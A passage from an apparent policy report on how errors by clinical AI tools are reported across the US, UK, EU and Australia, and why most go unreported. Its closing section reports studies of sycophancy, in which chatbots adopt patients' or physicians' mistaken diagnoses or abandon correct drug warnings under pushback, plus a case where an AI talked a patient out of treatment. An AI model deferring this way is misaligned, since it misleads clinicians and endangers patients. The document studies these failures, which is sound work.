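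This arrangement gives the vendor less financial reason to follow up on comments about wrong doses. The practice has more reason to follow up, but its lawyers may worry about what physicians type. A comment such as "wrong insulin dose again" in the vendor's log is probably not privileged, and a patient's lawyer could use it to argue that the practice knew about the problem and kept using the scribe.

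A hospital could negotiate an exception for faults that the vendor already knew about from its customers' feedback, which would give the vendor a financial reason to fix them quickly. But the vendor might also offer a thumbs-down button instead of a text box, to avoid learning about specific faults.

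## How do the UK, the EU and Australia collect reports?

The UK, the EU and Australia, like the United States, place most of the legal duty to report on the companies that make or supply medical devices. They define a reportable event somewhat more widely than the FDA does, and Australia has recently extended the duty to hospitals. But there is little evidence that regulators are receiving many reports about AI. The only published count appears to be from the UK, where the regulator received five reports about AI scribes in a year.

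### The UK's Yellow Card scheme

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and devices in the UK. Clinicians and patients can report problems to it through the Yellow Card scheme, which dates from 1964 and now has an online form for software and AI. NHS staff in Scotland use a separate route for devices. The scheme receives almost 100,000 reports a year about medicines and devices, according to MHRA's *How nurses can support patient safety through reporting adverse incidents* (2023).

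The MHRA counts near misses as adverse incidents, which it defines as events that "caused (or almost caused)" an injury, or that affected someone's diagnosis or treatment. In summer 2025 the agency urged GPs to report all suspected inaccuracies in AI tools and specifically warned them about scribes, as Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* describes. A GP commented under the article that doctors don't report the mistakes they catch in their own first drafts, and asked why AI should be different. One reason is that a scribe's error may recur at every practice that uses the same scribe, while a doctor's slip usually affects only that doctor's patients.

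The law does not require NHS organisations to send Yellow Cards. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, which advises NHS buyers of AI, calls reporting best practice and "an essential activity". However, the GMC, which licenses doctors, requires them to report device incidents that put patients at risk or could have done so. This requirement is in its professional standard, *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices*.

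When Pulse asked, the MHRA found no reports about AI scribes in its database. Later figures from the trade journal HSJ, reproduced by the charity Patient Safety Learning, show five reports in the 12 months to the beginning of May 2026. They concerned wrongly recorded information, files that failed to save, and patients' consent. British clinicians almost certainly saw more errors than that. In San Francisco, one university's clinics collected 467 comments about a scribe in 16 months.

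HSJ also searched the Yellow Card website for the 23 scribe suppliers registered with NHS England, and the site recognised only three. The MHRA said that people could fill out a separate form, but a GP who has just corrected a draft between appointments is unlikely to look for it.

### What manufacturers must report in Great Britain

New rules for device manufacturers took effect in England, Scotland and Wales in June 2025 (Northern Ireland follows EU device law). Under *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024), a manufacturer must report any serious incident, meaning one that led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, 10 days if someone died or their health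 deteriorated unexpectedly, and two days if there is a serious threat to public health.

These rules cover some AI failures that the FDA's rule would probably miss. A longer hospital stay counts as a serious deterioration, so if a patient spent two extra days in hospital because a sepsis score stayed low, the case could meet the test even if the patient was never in danger. Besides malfunctions, an "incident" can be a design or a set of instructions that makes a device hard to use safely, or a wrong result from a diagnostic device that informs a treatment decision. A haemorrhage missed by a head CT tool could therefore be an incident even if the tool's label allows for one miss in ten.

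Software usually causes harm indirectly, when a clinician or patient acts on what it shows them. MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* explicitly covers this kind of harm. In one example, an AI tool misses signs of a stroke on a brain scan. In another, an AI scribe's note includes advice that nobody gave during the visit, and the clinician does not remove it. A manufacturer can't avoid reporting such a case by blaming the clinician, because serious incidents that result from use errors are also reportable.

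Manufacturers must also report a trend to the MHRA if incidents become significantly more frequent or severe than they had foreseen and this could upset the balance of the device's risks and benefits. This rule suits the head CT tool that went from about four misses a year to ten, because a tool that still averaged four would miss ten or more in less than 1% of years. As in the United States, though, the manufacturer can see the trend only if hospitals tell it about the misses.

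Under the regulations, if the MHRA notifies a manufacturer about an incident that a nurse or other frontline worker reported, the manufacturer must consider whether the incident was serious and, if it thinks not, explain why. If the MHRA rejects the explanation, the manufacturer must treat the incident as serious.

Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices must also write a periodic safety update report every one or two years, depending on the risk class. The report must include estimates of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often. These figures could supply the denominator that MAUDE lacks, but the public does not see the report. The manufacturer sends it to the private body that certifies the device, if there is one, and the MHRA can ask for a copy.

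Manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices (Class I) need only write a simpler report every three years, with no estimate of use. They declare for themselves that a product belongs in Class I, and many AI products are in this class, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

### Ambient scribes in the NHS

Most of these duties no longer apply to ordinary scribes. Under MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026), a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a conversation, draft letters or suggest billing and diagnostic codes for a clinician to review. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself is a medical device.

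Marketing can also determine whether a scribe counts as a medical device. The MHRA gives the example of a scribe that only summarises visits but is a device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". If two scribes that work in exactly the same way made the same insulin error, but only one was marketed with such a claim, only that one's manufacturer would have a duty to report the error.

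The guidance reversed earlier advice in NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which had said that a scribe that used generative AI to summarise would probably be a device. NHS England also required suppliers on its national register to have at least a Class I registration. The Royal College of Physicians has expressed concern about the change. The MHRA's approach is a defensible reading of the law, under which a product's status depends on its intended purpose. But it is a step back for finding errors, because a wrong dose in a summary is as dangerous as it was before July. It is unclear whether the MHRA still wants Yellow Cards about scribes that are not devices.

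England has two other safeguards that do not depend on device law. One is Learn from Patient Safety Events, the NHS's national database of safety events. Staff usually file a report in their own organisation's incident system, which passes it to the database. The database accepts reports of events that harmed a patient or could have, whatever the cause, so it can include the insulin error. NHS England does not appear to have published a count of the events that involve AI.

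The other safeguard is a pair of clinical safety standards, one for suppliers of NHS software and one for the organisations that use it. Before a hospital or practice starts using a scribe, it must appoint a clinical safety officer and compile a hazard log, which lists each way the software could harm patients and what the organisation has done to prevent it.

In the insulin case, the safety officer could add "confuses similar-sounding numbers" to the log, warn colleagues, and require them to check every dose against the medication list. Nobody would have to show that the scribe had malfunctioned or that anyone was hurt. But each organisation keeps its own log, so if 50 practices use the same scribe, the other 49 won't see the entry unless the supplier or the national database alerts them.

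NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* also advises clinicians to state in a letter or summary that an AI scribe helped to write it. This would have helped the pharmacist who traced the overdose back to a signed note, because an investigator could then ask whether the scribe had misheard the dose. It might still be impossible to find out, because the same guidance allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary. Organisations may keep them for longer to monitor the tool's safety. A hospital could use this exception to keep all recordings for a few weeks, or a random sample.

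When the MHRA changed its position, it and NHS England wrote to NHS leaders. Their letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), asks boards to make sure that "incident reporting arrangements are clear and understood". It does not say where staff should report an error by a scribe that is not a medical device.

### What the UK's commission on AI has recommended

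The MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission published its recommendations a year later, and MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises them. The commission recommends continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use, and staged authorisation, in which a new model works under close supervision before it gets full approval. It also recommends letting the public look up a particular AI device's safety record, including any adverse incidents.

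In *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) planned to review reports from the United States, the UK and Australia. For the UK, they could search only field safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective action. If a clinician reports an AI error and the manufacturer takes no such action, other hospitals have no public record to find.

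According to HTN, the commission also wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, create a process for manufacturers to report falling performance, and let the MHRA fine companies that break the rules. The government had not responded when the commission published its report.

In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB, England's national safety investigator, announces an investigation of AI scribe use in hospitals and calls for "easy routes to raise concerns". Investigators can interview staff and examine notes, so they may learn more about scribe errors than they could from five Yellow Cards.

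### The EU's device rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation works much like the British rules, which borrow many of its definitions. Manufacturers have the same deadlines of two, 10 or 15 days to report a serious incident, which again includes incidents that might have led to death or serious harm. They must also report trends and write periodic safety update reports. The regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class, so manufacturers of that software must revise their safety update reports at least every two years.

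EU law requires member states to encourage nurses and doctors to report incidents, but does not oblige the clinicians themselves to report. Some countries, including Germany and France, legally require health professionals to report serious device incidents to the national authority. A German radiologist who suspects that a missed haemorrhage contributed to a death therefore has a personal legal duty to report it, while a British or American radiologist has no such duty.

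The EU appears to have published no count of reports about AI devices, and it has no public equivalent of MAUDE that researchers could use to produce one.

### Article 73 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a second reporting duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body, and systems that triage emergency patients. Under Article 73, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report a serious incident to the authorities in the country where it happened. The provider generally has 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities.

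The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Near misses do not count, because the harm or the breach must actually have happened.

For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries and deaths. If a patient dies after a sepsis score stays low, the manufacturer reports the death under device law, not under Article 73. But Article 73 applies if the score consistently underestimates risk in patients from one ethnic group and this amounts to unlawful discrimination. This is a useful addition, but the reports will probably depend on hospitals and companies comparing results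 between groups rather than on staff noticing the bias.

An ordinary scribe is neither a device nor on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 73 does not cover it.

The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay affects Article 73 indirectly, because the article has no systems to cover until the rules that class a system as high-risk apply.

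Medical devices may never come fully under the Act. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would also exempt these devices from most of the Act's direct requirements for high-risk AI.

### Australia

In Australia, the company that supplies a device, known as its sponsor, must report to the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA). The deadline is 48 hours for a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death or serious injury, and 30 days for an event that hurt nobody but could cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

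Australian hospitals have had their own legal duty to report device incidents to the TGA since March 2026. This matters for AI because a hospital may know about harm to a patient that the sponsor doesn't know about. Clinicians outside hospitals can report voluntarily.

In Australia, software that only supports a clinician's judgement can be exempt from registration with the TGA, but it remains a medical device and its sponsor must still report adverse events. In the United States, vendors of decision support software that is excluded from device law have no such duty. Australian device law also excludes scribes that only record what people said, but it covers those that propose a diagnosis or treatment.

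Errors by ordinary AI scribes therefore go to hospital and state systems. In Victoria, public hospitals record incidents whether or not they involve a device, and must notify the state's safety agency, Safer Care Victoria, of the most serious ones. A wrong insulin dose that was corrected would stay in the hospital's records.

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration publishes device reports in a searchable database but does not appear to have counted those about AI. Kale and colleagues found that the database had no search term for AI or machine learning. They planned to search for "software" and then check each report by hand.

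### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Who must report | Is software outside device law covered? | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow Card (UK) | Nobody by law; doctors have a professional duty | Unclear for scribes since July 2026 | Yes |
| Device law (Great Britain) | Manufacturers | No | Yes, if death or serious harm could have resulted |
| Learn from Patient Safety Events (England) | NHS trusts, under their contracts | Yes | Yes |
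| Device law (EU) | Manufacturers; health professionals in some countries | No | Yes, if death or serious harm could have resulted |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU, postponed) | Providers; hospitals must inform the provider and authorities | Yes, if the system is high-risk | No |
| TGA scheme (Australia) | Sponsors, and hospitals since March 2026 | No | Yes for sponsors, if a recurrence could cause death or serious injury |

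## Why do so few AI errors get reported?

Hospitals fail to record much patient harm, whether or not AI is involved. The best US measure comes from *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a July 2025 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

Reviewers read the medical records of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. The inspector general asked the hospitals whether they had captured each event in their incident reporting system or any other system they used to look for harm. Of the 266 events the hospitals answered for, they had captured 35% and missed 49%, and their answers for the other 16% were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals were no better at capturing severe events than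 temporary ones.

Staff reports account for only part of that 35%. Hospitals found most of the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%). HHS OIG's earlier *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) looked only at incident reporting systems and found that they had captured just 14% of harm events. The newer study also counts events that hospitals found without a staff report, so the fall in missed events from 86% to 49%, which the inspector general treats as a sign of improvement, is not a like-for-like comparison. The 14% is probably the better guide to frontline reporting, although it describes patients who left hospital in 2008.

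Hospitals do not report many of the events they capture to any outside body. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events externally, and that hospitals reported five of them. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death.

### From 1,000 errors to 21 reports

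An AI error becomes an incident report only if somebody notices it, links it to the AI, judges it worth reporting and files the report. Some errors drop out at each step. The table follows 1,000 errors in text that AI drafted for clinicians.

| Step | Share that passes | Errors left | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the error | 25% | 250 | Ratwani's account of simulations with AI-drafted messages |
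| They link it to the AI | 60% | 150 | Assumption |
| They judge it worth reporting | 39% | About 58 | HHS OIG's 2012 study of harm of all kinds |
| They file a report | 36% | 21 | The same 2012 study |

In the 2012 study, staff had reported 14% of the harm events to incident systems. Hospital administrators said that another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but had not reported this time, and that staff did not consider the remaining 61% reportable. By this account, staff considered 39% of the events reportable and reported 14 of every 39, or 36%.

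These rates may be too low for AI, because staff may never have noticed some of the events in the 2012 study, in which case the table counts part of the loss from unnoticed events twice. They may also be too high, because every event in the study had harmed a patient, whereas many AI errors are near misses, which staff are less inclined to report.

The result, about 2%, is within the range of older estimates, but that range is wide. Smit and Peddle (2025), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, cite studies in which clinicians reported 1% to 3% of incidents, and another source that puts error reporting in the United States at 40% to 50%. The researchers almost certainly counted different things.

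The example is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting how many reports a hospital would receive. If the form were so easy that staff filed every report they thought worthwhile, the number of reports would rise from 21 to about 58. If staff also thought every AI error they recognized was worth reporting, it would rise to 150. No improvement to the form or to staff attitudes would bring in the other 850, because staff either didn't notice those errors or didn't connect them to AI.

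### Noticing the error

The 25% rate for noticing errors comes from simulations Raj Ratwani described, in which 75% of physicians missed the error in an AI-drafted message. Healthcare Innovation's account of his remarks omits how many physicians took part and what the errors were, so the figure is only a rough guide. Ratwani does not blame the physicians, arguing that people are generally bad at tasks that require constant vigilance, so a human reviewer is not always a safeguard.

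Automation bias makes the problem worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers two explanations: users overlook the signs of an error, or they think the system's judgement is better than their own. In an experiment described in the report, 2,784 people who labelled data with AI help were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. A physician can change "40 units" to "14" in a second, but checking the number may mean opening the medication list or asking the patient again.

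Several experiments have measured how wrong AI advice affects clinical decisions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. The clinicians had to decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, for heart failure and for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. On the conditions that the AI had mostly got wrong, clinicians working without AI made the right decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the AI's predictions.

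The drop was larger for nurse practitioners and physician assistants (18 percentage points) than for physicians (10 points), but the study was too small to compare the groups reliably. If the difference is real, some of the staff hospitals rely on to notice AI errors are also the most likely to be misled by them.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, describes a bigger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Radiologists might soon learn to distrust a real product that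 was wrong 30% of the time, so the effect in practice could be smaller.

Clinicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other half, whose advice had no planted errors. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

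*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists were much harder to mislead. It put the rate of automation bias "in its purest form" at about 7%, and time pressure did not increase that rate. The pathologists tended to reject suggestions that contradicted their initial assessment, even when the AI was right.

That initial assessment may explain much of the difference. A pathologist who has already formed an opinion can compare it with the AI's answer, whereas a physician who edits an AI-written reply starts from the draft and may never work out an independent answer. The percentages also measure different things, since the 7% covers errors that the AI seems to have caused and the 75% covers errors that a reviewer let through. Even if clinicians missed only 7% of the errors in the worked example, the later steps would still reduce the 930 they noticed to 78 reports.

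A clinician who overrules a wrong output may not realise that the AI made an error. For example, a physician who treats a patient for pneumonia against the AI's advice may not learn for days whether the AI was wrong, and by then may have forgotten what it recommended.

### Omissions and missed diagnoses

Absurd errors are the easiest to notice. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, clinicians describe an AI scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for "plant care" and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a phrase meaning "patient reports no fun". Clinicians are unlikely to sign a note like that without a second look, but they could miss a mistaken "40 units" of insulin because it is an ordinary dose.

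An omission is harder to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The clinician has to remember what the patient said and realise that it is missing. Physicians can often do this soon after the visit if asked. In Taylor's pilot at UC Davis, where physicians usually rated the draft on the day of the visit, omissions were the problem they identified most often. A physician who signs 20 notes together at the end of the week would probably catch fewer.

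Sometimes clinicians cannot notice that an AI scribe's note is missing information because they never had that information. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits that contained 20 interpreter errors. In nine cases the interpreter left something out, and the same information was missing from one scribe's note in six of them and from the other's in seven. In one case, the interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well. A physician who relies on the interpreter cannot know that the note should mention it.

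Missed diagnoses are also difficult to report because the correct answer may not be known until much later. Clinicians may also feel reassured when an AI tool flags nothing. Jabbour and colleagues tested a version of their AI that withheld predictions likely to be wrong and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The clinicians first had to confirm they understood that this message did not mean the patient did not have the condition. Even so, they failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. The researchers suggest that some clinicians may still have read the message as a "no".

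If clinicians can misread an explicit warning in this way, they are at least as likely to misread a sepsis score that stays low. The resulting harm may look like the illness itself, since a patient whose sepsis treatment started six hours late can look much like one who arrived with severe sepsis. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the reasons hospitals gave HHS OIG for missing events, and in 20% of cases staff could not distinguish the event from the patient's underlying disease.

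### Linking the error to AI

Researchers do not seem to have measured how often staff who notice an error realise that AI contributed to it. The 60% in the worked example is a guess at an average, and the true figure must vary greatly between tools. If staff realised AI was involved 95% of the time, as they might with an AI scribe they switch on themselves, the example would end with 33 reports. If they realised it only 5% of the time, which is plausible for a model running unseen in the health record, it would end with about two.

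Scribe users generally know which product they have. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 British GPs in August 2025. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 140 identified the product, although they were choosing from a list. A nurse who sees a pop-up headed "Sepsis risk: high" has less information for identifying the model. The pop-up may show only the name of the records system, while the model has a different name in the hospital's contract and perhaps a third in the FDA's database. If the nurse writes "the sepsis alert" in a report, the safety team can probably work out which model it was, but somebody searching a national database could not.

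Ratwani warns that staff may also blame something other than the AI. Suppose a hospital uses AI to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and double-books the slots of those most likely to be absent. When both patients turn up, the clinic runs late and a physician rushes a visit. The physician would probably blame the booking office. Nicoleta Economou of Duke Health adds that staff and patients may not know that AI is influencing care, and that many settings have no consistent way to trace an event back to a particular AI system.

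AI errors are also harder to report when the harm appears much later. Suppose software marks nothing on a woman's mammogram and the radiologist agrees. Fourteen months later she finds a lump and goes to a different hospital, where a second radiologist looks at the old images and sees that the tumour was already visible. The old report names the first radiologist but not the software. Even if the second radiologist suspects that AI played a part, nobody at the first hospital may hear about it. Hospitals already miss some events after much shorter delays. Of the events that hospitals failed to capture in HHS OIG's study, they missed 4% because the events occurred after the patient had gone home.

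ECRI's survey suggests that uncertainty is common even among safety and quality leaders, who should know more about errors in their organisations than ward staff do. Of the respondents, 35% were unsure whether they had come across a wrong AI output, and 34% were sure that they had not.

The 9% who knew of an error that reached a patient or affected a decision amount to about 11 people. The true share could be higher, because some of the unsure respondents may have missed similar errors, or lower, because people who have seen an AI error may be more willing to answer a survey about AI. Respondents encountered AI scribes most often (37%), followed by decision support in the health record and chatbots (31% each), though that order may partly reflect which tools people can see.

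### Deciding whether the error is worth a report

Experiments have shown that clinicians miss AI errors, but there is very little direct evidence about what they do with the errors they notice. Most of what is known about the decision to report comes from studies of ordinary incidents, such as falls and drug mix-ups, so applying it to AI is an inference.

Clinicians probably report few of the AI errors they can fix immediately. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 practitioners at a hospital in Ontario. When practitioners could solve a safety problem on the spot, most did so without reporting it. They thought near misses did not deserve a report because the patient was unharmed. They also tended to see an individual patient's problem as a one-off. When a problem kept recurring, they regarded it as a routine part of the job and still did not report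 it.

Clinicians can reason the same way about AI drafts. The first time an AI scribe confuses "fourteen" with "forty", the physician may think it is a fluke. By the tenth time, the physician knows that the scribe often gets numbers wrong, and so checks every dose. Reporting seems unnecessary both times, even though the physician's knowledge of the pattern would protect colleagues' patients. Patients of new staff are at the most risk because those staff have not yet learned to check.

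Blease and colleagues found attitudes among GPs that fit this pattern. Of the 141 GPs who used AI scribes, 32% said they encountered errors often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, with no effect on patient care. The researchers did not ask whether GPs reported the errors.

However, 20 of the 141 GPs rated the errors as significant to critical, while the UK's device regulator received five reports about AI scribes from the whole country in the year to May 2026. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the GPs were rating errors in general, not counting dangerous incidents, and the survey attracted early adopters. Even so, this is some of the clearest evidence that clinicians notice important AI errors and do not report them, at least to the regulator.

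Staff also fail to report incidents because they are unsure what counts as one. HHS OIG found that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they saw them as known complications or side effects of treatment. Staff could easily come to see AI errors the same way, particularly if the vendor has told them to expect mistakes. For example, a physician who has read that "drafts may contain errors" may not think a wrong dose in a draft is worth reporting.

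Smit and Peddle reviewed 16 studies with 3,782 nurses and found similar confusion. In one study, 52% thought that a medication error had to be serious before they should report it. In another, 47% were not confident that they knew what a medication error was. Some nurses did not regard near misses as errors at all. These percentages may not apply in the United States or the UK, because none of the studies came from either country, and reporting rules and workplace cultures differ. But if nurses disagree about what counts as a medication error, a familiar category that training has covered for decades, they will probably disagree more about what counts as an AI error.

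Many clinicians also lack local rules to consult. In a March 2026 poll of 355 health professionals, 48% used generative AI at work every day, but only 27% said their organisation had a published policy on it, according to TechTarget's *Survey: GenAI governance falling behind rapid provider adoption*. A physician who gets a dangerous answer about a dose from an unapproved chatbot has a particular reason not to report it, because the report would reveal that they used the chatbot.

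Professional habits may also matter. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, describes a general medicine division where incident reporting had long been a job for nurses. Physicians could use the newer electronic system but reported much less. One nurse leader thought few people saw it as a tool for improving physicians' work. This could seriously weaken reporting of AI errors, since physicians are the main users of scribes, diagnostic chatbots and software that reads scans. A hospital whose nurses are excellent at reporting incidents could still receive few reports about these tools.

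### Finding the time, and hearing nothing back

Staff often say they have no time to report. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* describes focus groups at an English mental health trust where staff named time as the biggest barrier. They also disliked copying information that was already in other systems. Maternity staff in *Beyond the report* complained of complex forms and trouble logging in.

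Lack of time is probably an even greater obstacle to reporting AI errors, because they can be so frequent. Most of the scribe users in the GP survey saw more than 20 patients a day, and 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. A GP who sees 25 patients a day and finds errors in one note in five would have five faulty notes to report. Assuming each incident form takes five minutes, that would take 25 minutes a day, which could cancel out much of the time the scribe saves. Few GPs would do this for long, and a safety team could not read that many reports. Existing incident systems are designed for errors rare enough to report one at a time.

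Staff also lose interest in reporting when nothing seems to happen as a result. One midwife in *Beyond the report* had often suggested improvements on the form but could not recall ever getting a response. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* sorted 65 comments from staff about shortcomings in how their organisation processed reports. The most common complaint, made in 19 comments, was that reporting rarely led to changes. Another 12 comments were about a lack of feedback.

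HHS OIG's results suggest that these complaints are fair. HHS OIG had enough information about 48 captured events to tell whether the hospital had investigated. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them, and only 11 of those investigations led to improvements. At the same rates, hospitals would investigate about seven of the 21 reports in the worked example, and about five of those investigations would lead to improvements.

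A hospital may be unable to fix the cause of an AI error. It can reorganize its drug cupboard after a mix-up, but only the vendor can retrain an AI scribe's speech model. The physician who reported the insulin error might wait months for an answer while still correcting the same mistake.

### Fear of blame

Fear is harder to measure than lack of time because people's answers depend on how the question is asked. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* examined incidents that did not involve AI, in which nurses came into contact with patients' blood or other fluids. The nurses had a personal reason to report because they might need treatment, yet 232 of them had not reported every exposure. When these nurses rated a list of possible reasons, 45% strongly endorsed fear of being blamed or judged careless, more than any other reason. But when they had to choose the most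 important reason, 14% chose a long or complicated reporting process, while 12.5% chose fear of blame and another 12.5% chose not knowing how or where to report. Fixing only one of these problems would therefore leave most of the nurses' main reasons unaddressed.

*Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* surveyed 211 cancer care staff. Of these, 59% worried about legal action over adverse events and 48% thought they might be blamed unfairly, while 34% said they did not have time for the reporting system. The survey was not about AI, and it recorded worries rather than behaviour, so it does not show how often fear stopped staff from reporting.

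AI could in theory reduce this fear, because a physician who catches an AI scribe's error can blame the software, while a nurse who gives the wrong drug has to report a personal mistake. But this works only while the error is still in the draft. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* states the usual rule: "The clinician remains fully responsible for what is signed." If the physician in the insulin case had signed the note without noticing the "40", reporting the scribe's error would also have meant reporting their own failure to check.

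Clinicians therefore have the most to fear from reporting the errors that get past them, which are also the ones most likely to harm a patient. They can report a draft they corrected with little risk, but the practitioners in Hewitt and Chreim's study thought that kind of event was not worth reporting.

The vendor's contract may add to the worry, since a hold-harmless clause can leave the practice to pay if a patient sues. Ratwani thinks this imbalance already exists with health records software and that AI is heading the same way. A report can also create evidence of what the clinician knew. Suppose a physician reports in March that an AI scribe confuses numbers, but keeps using it because the clinic provides nothing else. If the physician then misses a wrong dose in June, a patient's lawyer may ask why they kept using it. The physician's legal protection would depend on where the report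 went and on local law.

It is unclear how many reports of AI errors this worry prevents. Half of the scribe users in Blease and colleagues' survey were only "slightly concerned" about medicolegal risk, and they had all continued to use the scribe. A physician who finds an ordinary error in a draft is probably more worried about the next patient than about a lawsuit. Legal fear is likely to matter more after a patient has been hurt, when the hospital most needs to know what the AI wrote and whether anyone checked it.

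## Which alignment-relevant failures can frontline reports reveal?

Clinicians can't report AI failures they don't notice, and some go unnoticed because the output looks right. This is a particular problem with alignment-relevant failures, in which an AI tool pursues something other than what its users intend. Six such failures are plausible in clinical work, and some would be much easier for a nurse or physician to notice than others.

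### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Chatbots sometimes accept a user's mistaken belief even when they would have answered correctly if the user hadn't stated it. Researchers call this sycophancy. It probably comes from training models on people's ratings of their answers. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of this method, points out that a model can seem more helpful by assuming the user is right.

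Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested five models with requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. A typical request is to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Three models complied with all 50 requests, although earlier tests had shown they could match the names almost perfectly.

Those models are now old. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including the current free versions of two popular chat assistants, on 1,391 cases. Each model read a case and listed the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then pressed a belief about the diagnosis three times without adding any symptoms. When the belief was wrong, the models made it their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations on average.

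That average includes several small models that a hospital would be unlikely to choose. The free versions did better, but when the wrong belief was close to the correct diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 still adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%.

Simulated patients who disagreed without naming a disease changed the AI's leading diagnosis more often than most of those who named one. A physician who asks "Are you sure?" about a correct answer may therefore end up with a wrong one.

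Clinicians may also get more agreement than patients do. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five models. In some trials, the user contradicted the model after it answered a medical question correctly. The odds that the model gave in were 2.62 times as high for users who claimed to be physicians as for laypeople, and 1.23 times as high for nurses. The rates were fairly low (9.0% for physicians and 5.1% for laypeople), and one model gave in less than 1% of the time. The greater deference to physicians is still worrying because hospitals rely on them to catch the models' mistakes.

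Suppose a physician wrongly believes that a drug is safe in pregnancy and rejects a chatbot's correct warning. The chatbot apologises and agrees. The physician thinks the software made a mistake and corrected it, so sees nothing to report. A colleague who read the whole conversation could see that the chatbot gave up a correct answer without any new evidence. That one transcript would be good evidence of sycophancy, but the final answer alone would not be.

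Other people sometimes see the consequences. Manoranjan and colleagues recount the death of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 an AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. He refused the treatment even after two doctors whose study the AI had cited contradicted the AI, and by the time he relented it was too late. An oncologist could report a case like this without knowing anything about the model, because the patient gives the AI's advice as his reason for refusing. But the report would not show whether the false belief began with the patient or the AI, and someone would have to read the conversation to find out.

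### Invented content and invented reasons

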